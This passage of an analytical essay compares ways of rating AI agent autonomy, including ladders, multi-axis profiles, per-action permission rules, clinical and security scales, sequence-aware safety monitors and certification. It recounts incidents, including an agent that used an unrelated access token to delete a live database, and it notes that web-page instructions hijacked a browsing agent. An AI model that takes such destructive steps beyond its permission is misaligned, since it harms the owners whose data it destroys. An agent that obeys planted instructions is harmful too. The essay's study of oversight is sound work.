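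This agent was probably at level 2 or 3 on the ladder of user roles, because Grigorev was following its work and could interrupt it. His presence would have reassured an assessor, but it didn't help because he hadn't noticed that the file had changed.

The third case involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent hit a problem with its credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database in nine seconds.

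Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete data. He says Railway, the company hosting the database, offered no way to limit what a token could do. Railway disputes this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but admits that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Railway later recovered the data and added a 48-hour delay before deletions through its programming interface become final.

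Crane also published the agent's explanation, which lists the rules the agent broke. The explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can produce a convincing account of its past behaviour whether or not the account is true. The token and the deletion request are firmer evidence, and Railway confirms both.

The table shows each agent's estimated ratings on the five dimensions, from 0 to 3. It splits permissions into what the owners instructed and what was enforced, because the two differed.

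| | SaaStr | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level on the ladder of user roles (1 to 5) | 3 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 |
| Action scope | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Permissions as instructed | 1 during the freeze | 2 | 2 |
| Permissions as enforced | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Check-in interval | 1 | 1 | Unclear, probably 1 |
| Goal latitude | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fallback responsibility | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three agents were near the middle of the ladder and low on the last three dimensions. The warning signs were in action scope and permissions, especially in the difference between the two permissions rows. Crane makes the same point when he calls a model's standing instructions "advisory, not enforcing".

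Mitchell and colleagues' scale would have flagged all three agents because they could write and run code. But it would also have flagged nearly every other coding agent, including the many that never delete anything important.

A profile of ratings wouldn't necessarily have given a better warning. Grigorev's agent had a 3 for action scope both before and after it replaced the state file. An assessor who relied on Crane's description of the token would have underestimated what the agent could reach. In both cases, a useful warning needed a specific fact, such as which systems the state file listed or what the token could delete.

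The important dimension is also easier to find once the outcome is known. These three cases became public because something went wrong, and there is no count of agents with the same ratings that worked without trouble. The accounts therefore show which facts would have mattered here, but not how often those facts predict a loss.

### Do assessors use the level alone?

A defender of levels can reply that no careful assessor would decide anything from the level alone, and published frameworks mostly support this. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses Feng and colleagues' levels as part of a wider risk assessment. *Recursive Governance* scores an agent's potential impact from 1 to 10, its autonomy from 1 to 5 and its tools separately. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a rating of what an agent can do informs the decision about how much autonomy to allow but doesn't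 determine it.

A second score doesn't always separate the issues, though. *Recursive Governance* gives the maximum impact score to an agent that can write directly to a trading system with no human confirming its actions. The paper's autonomy scale also measures whether a human confirms actions. Adding an approval step could therefore lower both scores, and someone who combined them would count the same safeguard twice.

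Using the autonomy level to decide which agents get a full assessment can also cause harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't rely on autonomy alone, but they suggest that agents that only carry out predefined workflows may need minimal oversight. The hypothetical payments agent fits that description because it pays invoices that match a purchase order. A company that screened its agents by autonomy might never ask how much money this one handles.

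These documents describe how organisations should assess agents, or how they plan to. They don't record what reviewers do when they have many agents to approve and little time. Reviewers' decisions, along with the information they had at the time, would be better evidence. If agents at the same level nearly always got the same controls regardless of what they could access, the level would be determining the outcome, even in a framework that requires reviewers to consider more.

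### Testing levels against profiles

Few if any published studies seem to compare assessments made with levels to those made with profiles. Such a study could start with written descriptions of perhaps 60 agents, covering their tools, credentials, tasks and supervision. Researchers would randomly assign professional assessors to rate each agent with a level, a profile, or neither. All three groups would read the same descriptions for the same time, then choose which agents to review first and which controls to require.

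The researchers would also need to know which agents were dangerous. Waiting for accidents would require a very large sample: if one agent in 200 had a serious accident in a year, following 2,000 agents for that year would yield only about ten accidents. A quicker method would be to run copies of the agents in an isolated environment, introduce faults such as an access token with too many permissions or a lost instruction, and measure the damage. The researchers could then count how many dangerous agents each group of assessors missed and how many harmless ones it flagged, and measure how closely its members agreed.

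The group without ratings matters because filling in a profile requires people to look at an agent's credentials and tools. If careful readers did as well without a profile, a company would gain more from giving reviewers time to read than from giving them a new form.

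## What would a multi-axis profile record instead?

The most developed proposal for a multi-axis profile of AI agents comes from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. They compared seven definitions of an agent that computer scientists published between 1995 and 2024, and drew from them four properties, each rated from 0 to 5: autonomy, efficacy (the agent's power to affect its surroundings), goal complexity (how involved a goal it can pursue) and generality (the range of tasks it can do).

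| Rating | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Does a single automated task | Pursues one goal fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take control | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | A set of closely related tasks, such as board games |
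| 3 | Does most tasks but needs the principal's input on critical decisions | Splits a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Balances and sequences many subgoals | Most domains of human cognitive work |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Also generates its own goals and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

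An agent's efficacy rating comes from a grid that combines two factors, how much the agent can change and what kind of environment it acts in. A simulated environment, such as a game, has fixed boundaries, and people can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the world only through people. In a physical environment, it acts on objects directly.

| How much the agent can change | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
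|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it only observes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A little | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A substantial amount | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Nearly everything | 3 | 4 | 5 |

### Four published profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrated the scheme with four systems. All are old by now, but the comparison between them still works.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
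| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools such as a browser | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy rating but differ on all three other ratings. AlphaGo chooses its moves alone, but people start and end the games and deal with technical faults. Claude can carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision. A register that listed only autonomy would not show that AlphaGo can affect nothing beyond a game of Go, while Claude can operate other people's software.

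Three of the six pairs can be ranked without weighing the dimensions against each other. Claude's profile dominates AlphaGo's and ChatGPT's, and Waymo's dominates AlphaGo's. Waymo's car is incomparable with Claude and ChatGPT because it can only drive, and ChatGPT is incomparable with AlphaGo because it has less autonomy but is higher on every other dimension.

Each rating also has its own use. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that autonomy should determine how closely people monitor an agent, and efficacy how strict its safety requirements are. Goal complexity affects how people can check the agent's work. They can compare a document summary with one written by a person, but there may be no such model answer for an agent that balances several aims over a long period. Generality helps determine whether industry-specific rules are enough.

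They add that giving the same model new tools or a memory changes the profile, and they recommend reassessing agents for each deployment. But their own four profiles describe whole products, as Feng and colleagues' levels do.

### A driving scale inside the profile

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy ratings from SAE's levels of driving automation, so autonomy remains a single ordinal scale within the profile. Such a scale is harder to apply to agents because they do many different jobs, while all cars do roughly the same one. "All tasks" has a fairly clear meaning for a car, but for an agent its meaning depends on how someone describes the job.

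The hypothetical payments agent does a single automated task, so it could get a 1. But it also does everything its job normally involves and alerts a clerk when a payment bounces, which fits a 4. AlphaGo is also hard to score. It does only one task but gets a 3, presumably because it plays the whole game by itself. Another rater could reasonably give it a 4, and then Claude's profile would no longer dominate AlphaGo's.

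The scale also measures different things at different levels. At level 2, the principal has to be ready to take control, which concerns fallback responsibility. At level 3, the agent needs input on critical decisions, which is closer to permissions. An agent that repairs its own failures but must ask before spending money fits neither description well.

### Two properties in one efficacy rating

The efficacy grid is simple addition. If c is how much the agent can change, from 1 (a little) to 3 (nearly everything), and e is the environment, from 1 (simulated) to 3 (physical), then every rating above zero is

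efficacy = c + e − 1.

This index combines two ordinal ratings, and it hides the same kind of difference as the ALFUS totals did. An agent gets a 3 if it can change a little in a physical setting, has substantial influence through people, or controls nearly everything in a simulation. A robot that nudges parcels along a shelf and a chatbot that advises thousands of patients could therefore get the same score, even though the robot needs an emergency stop and the chatbot needs somebody to check its advice.

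Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the first two of these ties to illustrate how a consequential environment can amplify limited abilities. They describe the grid as initial guidance, accept that its weights may need adjusting, and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could be added. A simpler fix would be to report c and e separately.

A harder problem is that the grid has no obvious column for software that acts on live systems. The payments agent isn't in a simulation, moves money without a person in between, and touches no physical object. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database is equally hard to place. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude 3 because they judge that it acts mainly through people, though they acknowledge that it can also act more directly by sending commands to other software. For most of the agents that companies now use, an efficacy rating should mainly capture direct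 action on software.

### What other proposals count

In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) proposed five dimensions, each graded as threshold, intermediate or advanced. The dimensions are environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, learning and adaptation, temporal coherence (keeping track of events and plans over time) and autonomy. Lassiter and Bent kept these dimensions and collected ways to measure them.

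Bent defines autonomy as operating without constant guidance, with an emphasis on handling errors. By this definition, a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when the battery runs low gets the same intermediate autonomy grade as a personal assistant that books travel and makes phone calls. The profile still distinguishes them because the vacuum cleaner is one grade lower on both environmental interaction and goals.

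Other proposals also describe the people around the agent. *Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) uses three dimensions: who makes the decisions, how far the system runs without human intervention, and who is responsible for the results. It focuses mainly on how these change over time. For example, a hospital might introduce diagnostic software as an adviser, and its doctors might gradually stop overruling it. The software would then have authority in practice, although nobody had changed a setting. Engin and Hand suggest tracking how often doctors override it. This would be useful, but a low rate could also mean that the software is usually right.

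A multi-axis profile would still have categories such as "high risk" but define them by cut-offs on the underlying dimensions, as doctors classify people as overweight at a body mass index of 25 and obese at 30. This example supports profiles less than it seems to, because body mass index combines height and weight into one number before any cut-off applies.

The engineer Steve Yegge popularised a ladder that ranks programmers by how much they trust a coding agent. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, argues that it mixes up agency, which is how far someone lets a single agent go, with orchestration, which is how well they coordinate many agents. Osmani still keeps a ladder of six levels, reasoning that orchestration matters only near the top. This seems right for people who loosen control over one agent before adding others, but the ladder has no good place for a programmer who runs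 ten agents at once and approves every command.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has the longest list, with 45 fields for each of 30 widely used agents. One field is the agent's level on the ladder of user roles, whose lead author, Feng, also worked on the index. Separate fields cover approvals, monitoring, stop controls, the actions an agent can take and any sandbox.

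Two of its entries show why the other fields are useful. Perplexity's Comet, a web-browsing agent, is at level 4 to 5. Agents that companies build with HubSpot's Breeze can reach level 5 when an event, such as a database change, starts them automatically. But Breeze agents work mainly with a company's internal databases and tools, which limits their effects outside the company. Comet reads web pages that anyone can write, and security researchers found that instructions hidden in a page could take control of it. Someone who knew only the levels would not know that malicious web pages are a greater concern for Comet.

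The index also had to give many products a range of levels. Claude Code is rated 1 to 4, depending on its mode, and that range excludes only the top level. The approvals field is more informative because it lists the actions that need permission: running commands, editing files, and reading files outside the starting folder. Tables that rate each action separately give even more detail.

The next table gives the part of each proposal that comes closest to each of the five dimensions used so far.

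| Proposal | Action scope | Permissions | Check-in interval | Goal latitude | Fallback responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Efficacy | Autonomy | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Autonomy |
| Bent; Lassiter and Bent | Environmental interaction | Autonomy | Autonomy | Goal-directed behaviour | Autonomy |
| Engin and Hand | None | Decision authority | Process autonomy | None | Accountability |
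| Osmani | None | Agency | Agency | Agency | Both axes |
| Staufer and colleagues | Action space, sandbox | Approvals | Monitoring | None | Stop controls |

Many of these matches are loose. Goal complexity, for example, mostly measures how hard a goal the agent can handle, and only its top rating includes the freedom to set goals. In the first two rows, a single autonomy rating covers permissions, check-ins and failures, so an agent that is high on one and low on another gets a rating in between. No proposal has a separate entry for the check-in interval, although it is probably the easiest of the five to measure. The index's monitoring field records whether users can see what an agent is doing, but not whether anyone actually monitors it.

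### Overlapping axes and competing lists

A profile is most useful if each rating adds new information, and some of these ratings don't. Suppose the owner of a delivery robot adds an approval step before every movement. The robot's autonomy rating falls. Its efficacy rating may fall too, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define an environment as mediated if a person has to decide before anything happens in the real world. The profile would then count one safeguard twice, as can happen in *Recursive Governance*.

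Bent concedes that the five dimensions interact and says, for instance, that a system's autonomy is closely tied to how well it can understand and manipulate its environment. The overlap is easier to see once the dimensions have measurements. Lassiter and Bent put the skilful use of tools under environmental interaction and again under learning and adaptation, where it is the lowest step in a hierarchy of abilities. An agent that often picks the wrong tool could therefore score lower on both dimensions.

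A measurement can also merge things that a profile should keep apart. For example, Lassiter and Bent list under autonomy the share of tasks in which a supervisor has to step in to approve an action, undo one or correct something else. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, experienced users approved fewer individual actions but interrupted more often. The combined share could stay the same even if supervisors shifted from approving actions to interrupting the agent.

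Researchers also disagree about which dimensions a profile should include. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat generality as one of four basic properties, while Lassiter and Bent place it under learning. Only Bent's scheme gives memory over time its own dimension. It is unclear how finely to divide the dimensions, since one measure that Lassiter and Bent list under goal-directed behaviour has five subscales.

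These disagreements partly reflect different purposes. Engin and Hand observe that lawyers care most about responsibility, engineers about how independently a system runs, and ethicists about who decides. A company can start with the controls it has to choose and include a dimension only if a different rating would change one of them, so it doesn't need to settle which list is correct. By that test, a company that has to decide which agents to sandbox would include action scope. It might leave out memory over time unless it has a rule about what agents may remember.

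### Missing entries and long profiles

A profile requires facts that outsiders often can't get. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of their 1,350 fields. The gaps were worst for safety and its evaluation, the information an assessor would most want, with 135 of 240 fields empty. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

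The index distinguishes "none found" from "none", so a blank doesn't mean that a safeguard is missing. Numerical profiles also need a way to mark unknown values. If an assessor enters 0 for an unknown action scope, the agents with the worst documentation will look the safest.

Length is a problem even when the facts are available. The filled fields in the index average 14 words, or about 500 words per agent. That is manageable for someone choosing between two products, but a manager with 50 agents would have to read 25,000 words and still wouldn't know in what order to review them. A profile of five ratings is much shorter, but a reader has to know what a 2 for goal latitude means, and people who use agents only occasionally may never learn.

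### Would two raters agree?

More ratings give raters more chances to disagree. If two raters agree on each dimension 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent across dimensions, they will produce identical five-part profiles only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

No published study seems to have asked independent raters to profile the same AI agents and reported how well they agreed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that researchers still have to choose and validate measurements for their dimensions. Bent describes the example profiles as purely illustrative, but they suggest that agents can be hard to grade. The Smallville agents, a group of simulated characters, are graded "intermediate to advanced" on three of the five dimensions, which covers two of the three available grades.

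The index comes closer to a test. A second annotator reviewed every entry, and the team resolved discrepancies in only 37 of the 1,350 fields, or under 3%. But reviewing an existing answer is easier than producing one independently, and many of the fields record plain facts such as price or place of incorporation.

Three studies of other subjects give some idea of how well raters might agree. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated work tasks, with at least two experts per task. They agreed moderately on how much human involvement a task could feasibly have, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Extra reviews had kept the ratings for each task close together, so raters without those reviews might agree less.

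Raters can also agree much more on some dimensions of a profile than on others. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), raters scored 11 AI benchmarks on eight dimensions and gave the same score in 81 of 88 cases. They agreed on all 11 benchmarks for four of the dimensions, but on only eight for the dimension about clarifying what a user wants, where they had trouble distinguishing two neighbouring levels.

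After scoring test questions, the raters in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) met to discuss why their scores differed. They had misread terms, lacked knowledge of some subjects, and in a few cases couldn't explain their own scores, possibly because they were tired. Clearer definitions would help raters avoid misreading terms, and a shorter profile would tire them less.

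A single level can hide such disagreements but doesn't prevent them. Two raters might both put a coding agent at level 3, one because it asks before installing software and the other because it rewrites its plan when the user objects. With a profile, a company could measure agreement on each dimension and rely only on those where it is high. Raters would probably agree most on action scope and permissions, because they can read much of both from an agent's settings, and least on goal latitude, because it depends on how they interpret the wording of a task.

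## Should a rating attach to the agent or to each kind of action?

The Defense Science Board's point that a system can be at several levels at once applies even to a profile of five ratings, because each rating still describes the agent as a whole. An agent could be free to read files, allowed to edit code only after a review, and not allowed to send money. It would then need three different ratings for permissions, which is only one of the five dimensions.

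The table shows an imaginary coding agent whose owner uses the kinds of rule described in Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets the agent use a tool without approval, an ask rule makes it wait for a person's approval, and a deny rule stops it from using the tool.

| Kind of action | Rule | What the programmer does | Actions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read project files | Allow | Nothing | 380 |
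| Run the tests | Allow | Nothing | 20 |
| Edit code | Ask | Reviews each change first | 30 |
| Send money | Deny | Makes any payment personally | 0 |

Rating this agent by what it usually does would be misleading. It takes 400 of its 430 daily actions (93%) without approval, which suggests wide permissions, but the programmer reviews every change to the code. If the programmer stopped reviewing changes, the share would rise only to 100%, but the agent could then put a bug into the product without anyone seeing it. Rating the agent by its strictest rule doesn't work either, because nearly every agent has something it may not do.

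### A clinical scale for one task and one action

In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, November 2026), Liu and Liu propose a five-level rating for software that helps clinicians make decisions. They assign a level to each task-action pair, meaning a particular action in a particular task, within the workflow where a hospital uses it, rather than to the agent as a whole. The examples below are invented.

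| Level | Name | Example with blood pressure medicine |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows the patient's past readings |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Suggests a higher dose |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the prescription and sends it once a doctor confirms it for this patient |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Changes the dose itself, within limits the hospital chose |
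| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages the treatment for months and revises the plan as readings change |

The same program could be at A3 for reminding patients to take a reading and at A1 for changing their dose.

Liu and Liu base the level on whether the software has the authority to carry out the action and whether a person authorises it in each case. They describe the configuration by how much the software influences the decision, how far its actions extend in time, and how far it can adapt its own scope.

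The scale has two important boundaries. The first is between A1 and A2, where the software starts preparing actions that a computer can carry out, such as a finished prescription, but a person must give explicit, informed authorisation for each case before the action goes ahead. The second is between A2 and A3, where the software can start acting without anyone authorising the particular case at the time.

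These boundaries divide the five levels into three groups, but the levels within the first and last groups seem to differ in other ways. Software at A0 and A1 can't carry out an action at all, so these levels presumably differ in how much they influence the doctor. Software at A3 and A4 acts without approval for each case, and these levels presumably differ in adaptability.

Liu and Liu propose that hospitals record the software's permissions and operating conditions, and link its authority to evidence from the place where it runs. They don't treat higher levels as a goal, and say A1 or A2 may remain the right choice. They apply the scale to documented systems and hypothetical scenarios, but only to illustrate how to classify them. Independent researchers still have to test whether different people assign the same levels, whether hospitals can use the scheme, how much work it takes and how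 it affects care. Agreement on levels may be the hardest of these to establish, because raters must first agree on where one action ends and the next begins.

A draft law in Utah makes a similar distinction but applies it to the system. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), an assistive system takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's decision. A directive system can act under a protocol approved in advance, and a provider reviews the action later. An integrated autonomous system can diagnose, treat or prescribe without a provider first properly checking the result for that patient. A program that drafts notes and renews prescriptions under a protocol seems to fit both of the first two classes, whereas Liu and Liu's scheme would give it two ratings.

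### The Security Autonomy Matrix

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity specialist, reached a similar conclusion about agents that do security work. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, proposes a table with one row for each workflow in which an agent's mistakes could be costly or hard to reverse. Each row records five decisions:

- how independently the agent may take each kind of action
- which person answers for its actions
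- at what point a person approves, overrides or reverses them
- what harm remains possible, and which safeguard limits it
- which events reopen the decision, and on what date it expires

Zeltser's main example is an agent that removes phishing messages from employees' mailboxes. It can read every mailbox on its own, but a person approves each deletion because a mistake could permanently remove a legitimate message. In a summary for SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, Zeltser sorts actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, because mistakes in each have different consequences.

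The summary also explains how a company could safely give the agent more autonomy without improving the model. If the agent quarantines suspicious messages instead of deleting them, an administrator can restore any that it removed by mistake, so the agent can handle routine removals alone. The company might withdraw that permission if the agent removed two legitimate messages in a quarter, and would reconsider it after a significant change of model, because the agent's record would reflect the old model's performance.

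An auditor who reads only "level 3" doesn't learn who approved it or whether the approval predates the current model. The record may be more useful than the levels in it, since many companies have no such record. Zeltser cites a 2026 SANS survey in which 39% of organisations said they used generative AI for security work informally, with no policy.

Liu and Liu (2026) also consider reversibility in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, a companion article about machines that touch patients. They argue that competence is necessary but not sufficient for permission to act, which should also depend on whether staff could detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse or treat its effects, and limit the consequences. A machine that is very good at turning patients over in bed might still need a nurse beside it, because an injury from a fall could be permanent.

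### Does this rescue the ordinal scale?

For a single action, an agent's autonomy may depend only on whether a person approves the action, which gives the levels an obvious order. The agent has least autonomy when a person performs the action, more when it acts after approval, and most when it acts without approval. A third scheme, from *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), supports this because its five levels, which are defined separately from permission to take part in an action, fall into the same three groups.

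| Scheme | The agent can't carry out the action | The agent acts after approval | The agent acts without approval each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Liu | A0, A1 | A2 | A3, A4 |
| Zeltser | Manual, Advisory | Supervised | Conditional, Independent |
| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* | A0, A1 | A2 | A3, A4 |

Zeltser calls the step from Supervised to Conditional the biggest jump in authority. The agreement is encouraging, although the schemes may draw on the same earlier work, since Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 list already included approval before action. The schemes agree less at the top of the scale. An agent at Liu and Liu's A4 adapts how it manages a patient, while an agent at the other scheme's A4 can delegate some of its authority to subordinate agents.

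So a three-rank scale works fairly well for one action, but current products blur its middle rank. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent's actions must pass another model's check, but no person approves them. A user who approves a test command can also choose not to be asked again. Claude Code then usually saves a rule that applies to every later session in that project, as Anthropic explains, so this one choice can move the action up a rank for months.

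Adding ranks above approval brings back the earlier difficulty. Suppose one phishing agent may delete 10 messages an hour and a person checks its work once a day, while another may delete 100 an hour and a person checks its work every hour. The first can delete up to 240 messages between checks, and the second up to 100. Both are "Conditional", and which one has more autonomy depends on whether the hourly limit or the time between checks matters more.

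It is also hard to decide what counts as one kind of action. A shell command can read, write, send or delete, so a single rating for "run commands" may cover almost everything the agent can do. Narrower categories are harder to enforce. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code rule against the usual command for publishing code doesn't match the same command written another way.

Ratings for single actions don't rank whole agents, either. With Zeltser's five kinds of action and three ranks for each, an agent has a profile again, only with kinds of action as its dimensions. If the ratings were random and independent, one agent's profile would dominate the other's in

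2 × [(2/3)⁵ − (1/3)⁵] ≈ 0.26

of pairs, or about one in four. The change of unit makes each rating clearer, but a company that wants to know which agent to review first still has to weigh deleting against spending.

### Harmless actions in a harmful sequence

Rating each action separately can also miss the harm that individually harmless actions do together, a problem that whole-agent ratings don't have. Suppose a company's support agent prepares a monthly update for 30 outside partners and is allowed to read customer records, save notes and message the partners without approval. A crude measure of a leak is the number of private records multiplied by the number of outsiders who see them.

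| What the agent does | Private records | Outsiders | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads customer records | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Saves them in a working file | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Sends partners an ordinary update | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Does all three and attaches the working file to the update | 2,000 | 30 | 60,000 |

An assessor who rated the first three rows separately would find nothing wrong. Adding the ratings or taking the highest wouldn't help, because each is zero. The ratings don't record whether data can flow from one action to the next. If the agent could send only a fixed text with no attachments, its actions might get the same ratings, but this leak couldn't happen.

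Requiring approval for sending would work if the person opened the attachment, but they would also have to check every harmless update and might soon stop looking.

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tested whether a checker can detect such sequences by judging each step separately. They ran an agent built on Claude Sonnet on 40 office and computing tasks in a simulated environment. The agent broke a safety rule in 38 of the 72 runs they kept for testing. A language model that judged each step with no memory of the earlier ones caught 20 of these and wrongly flagged 13 of the 34 safe runs. A monitor that tracked what data the agent had seen, which tools it had used and whether its actions were reversible caught 36 and wrongly flagged 4 safe runs.

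The comparison is biased towards the monitor, because it used much the same rules that the researchers used to label the runs. Those rules were based mainly on which tools and files the agent used, and didn't distinguish an email containing private data from one containing a properly cleaned summary. This may partly explain why all 100 runs of the research and communication tasks counted as violations. Still, showing the judge the three most recent actions raised its score only from 20 to 22, so a little context may not be enough.

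The monitor also combined its three ratings into a single ordinal risk level. Across all tasks, agents at the "mild" level were more likely to break a rule within five steps than agents at the "critical" level (46% against 30%). Mild states were especially common in communication tasks, where the next step was often an email. Within each type of task, agents at higher risk levels were more likely to break a rule.

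Anthropic's study of nearly a million tool calls found that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. But Anthropic scored the calls one at a time and, like the judge, couldn't see how they fitted into longer sequences. The low figure is therefore good evidence about single actions but much weaker evidence about what the agents did overall.

An agent can reveal sensitive information by combining pieces of data that aren't sensitive on their own. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) describes an agent that reads a person's bank statement, calendar, contacts and search history while preparing a report for the person's manager. The agent infers that the person may be looking for a job with a competitor and includes this in the report. A rule that checked only for confidential files could miss this, because the agent inferred the information instead of copying it from a file.

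### Rules for combinations

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches the rule to the data, giving each piece a list of permitted destinations. When an agent combines two pieces, the result may go only where both could go. For example, if customer records may go only to internal tools, and a public price list may go to internal tools and partners, a summary of both may go only to internal tools. The method depends on accurate descriptions of the tools and covers only data movements that the system can detect.

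Others restrict combinations of abilities. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) lists ten risky combinations, such as reading files together with outgoing network access. The list would flag the support agent, but also many ordinary coding agents, because it includes writing files together with starting programs.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lets an unsupervised agent have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. The rule is meant to defend against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads. If the support agent reads only trusted records, it has just two of the properties, so the rule wouldn't stop it from sending the partners the wrong file. Meta says the rule isn't sufficient protection against an agent's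 own mistakes.

Even a check on everything one agent can do may be too narrow. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden result together even if neither can reach it alone. The proof assumes only that the result requires two abilities at once and that each agent has one of them. In the company's case, one agent might read the customer records and save them to a shared folder, and another might send the folder's contents to the partners. Neither agent could leak the records alone, so an assessor would have to look at the folder they share.

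## What is the case for keeping a simple scale?

Few companies will rate every kind of action and check every risky combination for each agent they use. Defenders of simple scales can argue that a rough rating is more useful than a precise one because people will actually apply it. They can also argue that a scale needn't be rough if it measures only one thing.

### One question about the user

Feng and colleagues' scale ranks agents only by the user's role, and the user has less influence at each higher level. On this view, the scale isn't flawed for leaving out how capable an agent is or what it can access, because it is meant to measure only one thing. Some decisions will still require that other information.

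Treating the autonomy level as a design choice, separate from capability and environment, helps developers see options they would overlook if they assumed that autonomy must rise with capability. Feng and colleagues give reasons for choosing a low level even when the model could do more. Someone learning a language gains more from practice than from a finished translation, and in high-stakes expert work somebody has to answer for mistakes. Level 5 may suit a sealed-off simulation, or material so complex that users would make the result worse.

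The user's role is less clearly a single thing. Feng and colleagues call user involvement "multifaceted". Suppose a coding agent asks the programmer only to approve important steps, but the programmer can take over its work at any moment. The approvals fit level 4, while the power to take over fits level 2. A defender of the scale could rate only what the agent asks of its user. That would restore the order, but the rating would ignore the programmer's power to take over, which could matter a great deal in an emergency.

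Newman (2020), in *Coming to Terms*, objects to levels of autonomy in aviation for a different reason. Newman argues that for any one task, a machine is either autonomous or supervised. Supervision requires somebody who is watching and able and willing to step in. Someone who watches but can't intervene is only observing, and if nobody is watching, the machine is working autonomously even if someone could intervene. A flight that people call partially autonomous is a mixture of autonomous and supervised tasks. For example, a drone might take off and navigate unsupervised but need a supervisor for a harder task or in bad weather.

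Newman also argues that the user, not the designer, decides how autonomous a machine is: "the developer creates automation, and the user grants autonomy." For example, two programmers can run the same coding agent with the same settings, and one may watch it while the other goes to lunch.

A defender of a simple scale can reply that much of this dispute is about a word. Newman accepts "levels of automation", with autonomy as the highest, so the scale of user roles could be kept under another name. An all-or-nothing verdict on each task is also an ordinal scale, with two ranks. The point about users is harder to answer, because a designer can decide how much freedom a product allows, but somebody has to check separately how much supervision it gets.

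### Certificates for a maximum level

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, issue autonomy certificates for agents. Each certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. The outside body would run its own tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes.

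Other developers, and even other agents, could check an agent's certified autonomy level before working with it. This could help someone assembling a team of agents. If the agents were all at level 1, they would wait for instructions, and if they were all at level 5, they might communicate so little that nobody could steer them.

A certificate would apply only to a particular model, set of tools and environment, so the developer would have to renew it after changing any of these. That partly answers the objection that an owner can make an agent riskier without changing its level. Giving the hypothetical coding assistant the database password might prompt a new examination, but the assistant would pass because the examination would cover only its level, which the password would not have changed.

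The outside body would also need a way to determine an agent's level. Feng and colleagues suggest first running the agent on a set of tasks without help. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it is at level 5. Otherwise the testers repeat the tasks, adding more help from a user each time, until the agent reaches the threshold. The user first approves or rejects steps, as at level 4, and if that isn't enough, gives advice, as at level 3.

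This test makes the level depend on capability, which the definition was supposed to exclude. With a threshold of 80%, an agent that completes 85% of the tasks alone is at level 5. If the testers chose harder tasks and its success rate fell to 70%, its level would fall too, although its design hadn't changed. An agent built to work alone but bad at its job would also miss level 5, and it may be the agent people most need to be warned about. The fault is in the test, not the scale, since testers could instead record when the agent stops for its user and what the user can do.

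### Who pays when an agent causes harm?

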